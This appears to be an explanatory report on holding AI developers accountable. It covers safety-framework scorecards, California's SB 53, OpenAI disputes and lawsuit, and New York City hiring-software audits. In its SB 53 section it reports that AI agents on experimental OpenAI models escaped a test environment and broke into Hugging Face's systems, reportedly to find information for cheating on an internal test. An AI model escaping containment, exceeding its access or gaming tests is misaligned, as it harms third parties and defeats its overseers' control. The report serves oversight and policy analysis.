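At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Between the two summits, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found 12, and named six signatories that had published none, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

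Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept, for example as a number of deaths. Each framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

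The median score among the 12 companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

AI companies may score low against the standards of the nuclear industry only because AI is a young field. To allow for this, Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing framework on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies can't easily blame this gap on not knowing what to do, because other industries have long had boards, risk officers and internal auditors, and at least one AI company has already written down a fairly strong version of most of the relevant commitments.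 On risk analysis the best available score is only 39%, so companies may be waiting for methods that don't yet exist.

These scores are based on documents, so a company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and it keeps the credit if it ignores its own rules. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leaders in AI capability. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are far from building a dangerous model and won't have to keep those promises soon.

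Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, xAI had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly through an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. Its next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or simply wanted more flexibility.

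### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators. The evidence included published documents, independent benchmark results, incident records and the companies' answers to a survey. The experts gave grades from A to F in six areas, and FLI averaged the grades.

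The table sets the overall grades beside the other scores. A dash means that the researchers did not score the company.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 41 | 77% | 20% | C |
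| Meta | 31 | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | – | – | None published | D- |
| Alibaba | 26 | – | – | D- |
| xAI | 14 | – | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | 32 | – | – | F |
| Mistral | 18 | – | None published | F |
| IBM | 95 | 53% | – | – |

The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. No company scored above a D+, and six of the nine failed. FLI also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer described this as a "moving goalpost".

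### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made the best known of these pledges in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out levels of capability and the protections each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the protections were not ready in time. The original wording was a little less direct. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

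Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy now has sections on what the whole industry should do, a "roadmap" for Anthropic's own safety work, and Risk Reports and outside review of them. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to keep what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable. It was blunter with Business Insider, blaming "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to the news site Firstpost.

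The competition point is a serious one, because if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful developer may produce the dangerous model anyway. The previous version of Anthropic's policy already allowed for this. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. They also warn that under such clauses, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

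The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely saw the withdrawal of its pause pledge as a broken promise, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always included a commitment to update it regularly, and Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining this change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. But a pause pledge matters most when pausing would hurt the company. If competition is a sufficient reason to withdraw the pledge, outsiders should have given it little weight from the start, because a company with a model worth pausing will nearly always have competitors.

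Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and its policy page links to a marked-up copy of each revision. By then both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing. FLI points out that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all agree to stop at the same time under terms others can verify.

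### Weights, interests and incentives

Every overall score depends on decisions about what matters most. FLI lets its reviewers choose their own weights and keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C reflects general agreement or a wide split. Stelling and colleagues publish their weights and their reasons for all 780 scores, though the weights are still their own judgement. The Transparency Index counts every question equally, which is also a choice of weights. It has 12 questions on how companies acquire data and 10 on risks and the measures against them, so a company could gain more points by answering all the data questions than by answering all the risk questions.

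Companies' rankings can change depending on what a scorecard counts, which the ranking alone doesn't show. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard they cite, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They explain that they looked only at written commitments, while other graders also count things like safety research.

Some graders also campaign for particular policies or have ties to the companies. Sneha Revanur, one of FLI's seven reviewers, runs an organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. One of FLI's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it can be done safely and with public support. Another is whether the company answered FLI's own survey. The first rewards a political position that a company could reject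 while testing its models very carefully. These two indicators are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they give a company with a bad grade an easy reason to dismiss the grade.

SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's assessment with 24%. The Stanford institutions behind the Transparency Index have partnerships with Google and IBM. Both teams disclose these ties, and Wan and colleagues say the partnerships didn't affect the Index's scores. Both teams also publish their reasoning for each item, so readers can look for signs of favouritism, which they can't do with FLI's confidential grades.

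Companies also learn how to score well. For the 2025 Transparency Index, the researchers gave companies a sample answer to each question, and almost every answer from IBM follows the sample's format. This may be harmless for disclosures, since a researcher who needs to know how much energy a model used can use the figure whether IBM published it out of principle or to get a point. Tailoring answers to the scoring is more of a problem with promises, because a company can raise its SaferAI score by adding a paragraph about a risk committee, even if the committee never meets.

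Defenders of the indices usually argue that comparing companies exposes both excuses and retreats. If one developer publishes a figure, its rivals cannot easily say that publishing it is impossible, and once somebody has recorded what a company said last year, the company can't quietly say less this year. The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind support this argument, as do the answers that AI21 Labs and OpenAI withdrew. In each case, though, the evidence came from comparing two texts, and the headline scores were much less informative. FLI gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ in winter 2025, before the company dropped the pause pledge, and C+ again in summer 2026.

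To find out whether companies with high scores make safer models, someone would have to compare the scores with independent tests of the models, as Edelman did for privacy seals. Until then, the indices are most useful for showing where a company has said nothing, or less than before. The only penalty they can bring for either is bad publicity. California's SB 53, by contrast, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework.

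## California's disclosure law and the OpenAI cases

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes large AI developers legally answerable for some of the statements that the indices grade. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as milder than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and lets the state fine them for breaking those rules or misleading people about them, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

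### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

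| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must include risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
| Summarise the risks of using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
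| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials or, for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |

The framework covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

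A developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its protections, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the strength of the protections, and no official has to approve the framework. The developer therefore writes the standard that the state will hold it to, and can change that standard if it publishes the new version with a justification. This allowed Anthropic to drop its pause pledge in February 2026. Unexplained changes of wording, like those at xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, would now be riskier if they were material.

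The transparency report can be part of a system card. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the last requirement by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

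This duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others. A developer does not have to publish a report on experimental models that stay inside the company, although its framework must cover the risks of using them. The summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, as are incident reports. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly account of incidents without identifying the companies.

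Employees may know things that no published document contains, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. This protection does not cover reports to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

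SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law but cannot be fined under this clause.

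### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm by hacking. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the arguments on both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

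The two sides disagree about when the framework requires safeguards meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project says a high cybersecurity rating is enough to require them. OpenAI says they are necessary only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It gave this reading in the safety report published with the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intention there.

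If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI needed the safeguards as soon as it gave the model a high rating, and the group saw no sign of them. If OpenAI is right, it needed them only if GPT-5.3-Codex also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something easier that should indicate autonomy, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. They concluded that the model did not have long-range autonomy.

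The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the rule that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's timing is hard to defend. If the framework was ambiguous, readers could not have been sure in January that OpenAI would require both conditions. OpenAI settled the question in its own favour in a document released with the first model the question affected. It could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework beforehand and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows.

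The benchmark argument is less decisive, because a model can lead its rivals and still fall short of a threshold. But the lack of a stated threshold for long-range autonomy also weakens OpenAI's defence, because outsiders can't tell what score or level of performance would have made OpenAI add the safeguards. More access would not have solved this, since the public could already use and test GPT-5.3-Codex.

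Good faith might not protect OpenAI completely. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, such as OpenAI's claim to have complied, but not the separate violation of failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the ambiguous passage required, and SB 53 provides no rule for this. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Applying that principle to safety frameworks would encourage developers to write them more clearly.

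The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not take the case to court itself under SB 53. Its evidence came from comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before the law existed, but in 2026 a mismatch between them could lead to a fine.

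### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and outside researchers have since examined how the company monitors its agents.

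OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53 only if it was a "critical safety incident". The law has four definitions:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

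"Loss of control" describes the event well, but it counts under the law only if somebody is physically hurt, and nobody reported an injury. The agents broke into another company's systems, which is different from stealing a frontier model's weights, and weight theft also counts only if it causes an injury. The damage was also far below the catastrophic level, which even a $900 million attack that injured nobody would not reach.

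The definition concerning deception is the most open to dispute. A test of hacking ability isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exception for tests may not apply. But the definition applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI itself and their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. Escaping from a test environment doesn't establish either. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the attack, although the Attorney General could argue that it did.

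The developer makes this judgement first, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from seeing whether it filed a report. The 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have to report fewer incidents.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. It also asked for stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary.

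Compulsory monitoring would address incidents that a developer never notices. But unless lawmakers also changed the definitions, a developer might have to watch for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without having to report it.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first case brought by a state over the cyberattacks. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. The title page does not cite SB 53.

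The penalties also come from the older law. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the maximum for the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would be $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person a statement reached, as a separate violation.

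SB 53 could still matter in the case, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state's allegations would suit such an argument, since the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and SB 53 treats failure to follow a framework as a violation in itself. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the alleged failures include not setting up the continuous monitoring that the Preparedness Framework calls for. However, SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while the state is also asking the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. This may be one reason the state is relying on the older laws.

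The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled people about its testing by promising strict control, constant oversight and test environments secure enough to contain its models. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and kept testing despite evidence that its protections were too weak. The state also objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models. Removing them can be a legitimate part of testing, since a model's refusals may hide what it can do, but it makes secure containment more important.

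After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This admission is good evidence that the monitoring was inadequate. To show that OpenAI misled the public, the state must also establish what the company had promised and how people would have understood it.

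The complaint cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 occasions during testing when the company lost control of its agents. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest that there were 80 similar attacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor, and outsiders can't judge how many were serious without a description of each one.

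OpenAI gave the number to Bonta's office, which can demand evidence and had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. The state complains that it received only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If this is true, even an investigator with legal powers has been unable to check much of OpenAI's account.

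OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they should not have. This supports OpenAI's point that other labs have the problem too, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. Pusateri also said that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

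According to Reuters, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents in September, in which it promises to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This goes well beyond SB 53's reporting duty, and it is another promise against which the public can judge the company's silence on most of the 80 cases. No court has yet ruled on the lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI broke the law.

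### Precise and vague promises

A penalty for false statements can make true ones more believable. Suppose a developer promises that outsiders will test each new model for four weeks before release. The promise carries little risk for a developer that means to keep it, but one that plans to skip the tests risks a fine every time. Making the promise can therefore signal that a developer intends to keep it, much as education signals ability in Spence's model.

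Outsiders can learn more from a developer's promise to run safety tests when the likely penalty for breaking it is larger. If skipping the tests saves a careless developer $5 million, and the state has a 20% chance of winning the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is only $200,000, so the developer still saves money by breaking its promise. Whistleblower protections should raise the chance that the state finds out, and bad publicity or a wider lawsuit could cost more than the fine. But SB 53's penalties alone may not deter a rich company from breaking an expensive promise.

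A developer can also avoid most of the legal risk by promising "appropriate testing", because it is very hard to prove that a developer failed to do that. SaferAI's graders marked companies down for writing "we may", but under SB 53 that wording is legally safer than "we will". A careful company that promises a lot could therefore face more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard, since a developer need only choose a plan, follow it and be honest about it.

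There is still a reasonable case for such a law. California's older consumer law already covered misleading statements, but SB 53 also requires large developers to say how they handle catastrophic risk. If their wording is vague, readers can at least see that. Published thresholds may also sometimes affect developers' decisions. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. That was only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so the company had other reasons to be cautious.

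SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require an outside audit either. It requires large developers to publish similar information and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI do agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with duties under the AI Act that have applied since August 2025 and that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Some members of the US Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits of developers of the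 most powerful models.

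## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited by outsiders. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and state officials have since looked for the audits, read them and reviewed the city's enforcement. Their work provides fairly good evidence on whether compulsory audits let outsiders check a claim.

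### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

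The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each therefore needs an audit, while an employer that gives the same tool's score 30% and an interview 40% probably doesn't.

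Auditors must not have helped develop or sell the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. They don't need DCWP's approval. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

Every audit must report impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

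impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 140 of 500 women (28%), the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The US federal agencies that enforce job discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove illegal discrimination. In this example, the tool would have to select 160 women to reach 0.80.

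Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, and DCWP's guidance says that the law doesn't require employers to act on the results. The city's rules illustrate the calculation with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median. The ratio for Asian women, their rate divided by that of Hispanic men, is 0.33. An employer that published this result could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

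Ratios for small groups can change a lot by chance. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still include the reason, the group's number of applicants, and its selection or scoring rate.

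### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, but didn't submit applications. After verifying the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

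These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a completed audit private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

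An employer with bad results has a reason to keep them private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below the four-fifths guideline, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports did. The interviews are informal evidence, but they support the suspicion that employers mostly published good results.

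*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This looks less favourable than the finding by Wright and colleagues, but the two are compatible because each report contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues had 13 different reports with about 30 ratios each, so their nine low ratios could have been spread over as many as nine reports. Some employers therefore publish unflattering numbers, which the public would probably not have seen without the law.

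### How far to trust the published ratios

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, so auditors have to leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of the audits. They calculated how much the gaps could matter by supposing that every applicant with missing information belonged to one group. For example, if a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known members, and the most selected group had a rate of 45%, the reported ratio would be 0.89. If 25 more applicants belonged to the group and the tool had rejected all of them, the group's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.71. If the tool had selected all 25, the ratio would be 1.16.

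On this assumption, the true values of 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, a reported ratio of 0.89 may not be good evidence that a tool meets the guideline.

The law lets auditors use "test data" in place of real applicants' records when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. DCWP sets no requirements for how auditors produce this data. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the resulting ratios would be about the same whether or not the real tool was fair.

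Employers may also rely on an audit that pools records from several companies using the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools made by HireVue. Pooling gives an auditor more data, but it can hide what happens at one company, particularly if that company sets its own cut-off score.

### The Comptroller's review

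DCWP could have found out much of what the researchers couldn't, but it made little effort to do so for the first two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had examined audits posted by 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

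Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had taken the 32 names from researchers' lists of companies with published audits, so neither check could find an employer that had illegally published nothing.

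DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. So few complaints were poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One test caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, applicants would rarely know how much weight an employer gave to a score.

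DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to monitor the yearly audits and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could show whether an employer was right to call its tool exempt. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, though their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

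DCWP is better equipped in late 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

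Connecticut and Illinois have taken different approaches from New York. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to give notice but not to commission an audit. Courts there may still consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, whereas New York's law only requires employers to measure and publish something related to that effect.

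### What an impact ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure how well a tool chooses employees. A program that selected 40% of applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.00 in any large group, but it would be useless to the employer. Two tools that each selected 40% of men and 28% of women would both have a ratio of 0.70, even if one accurately predicted job performance and the other rewarded a hobby more common among men. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to compare each tool's scores with how well people later did the job, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

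The ratio can also fail to reveal bias in how an employer uses a score. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The required ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The required calculations don't cover age or disability. The audits also contain no figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who learns that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a person reading the applications would be fairer.

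An auditor can calculate all the required ratios from a spreadsheet of past decisions without running the tool, so the audit doesn't require even black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law lets auditors decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence. Some vendors still make broad claims based on their audits. Gerchick and colleagues quote one that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

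### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial interest in their clients, but the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor known for harsh reports may lose business to one known for lenient ones. The same conflict of interest arises when frontier AI developers choose and pay their own outside assessors.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm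 could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to carry out properly, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

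- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

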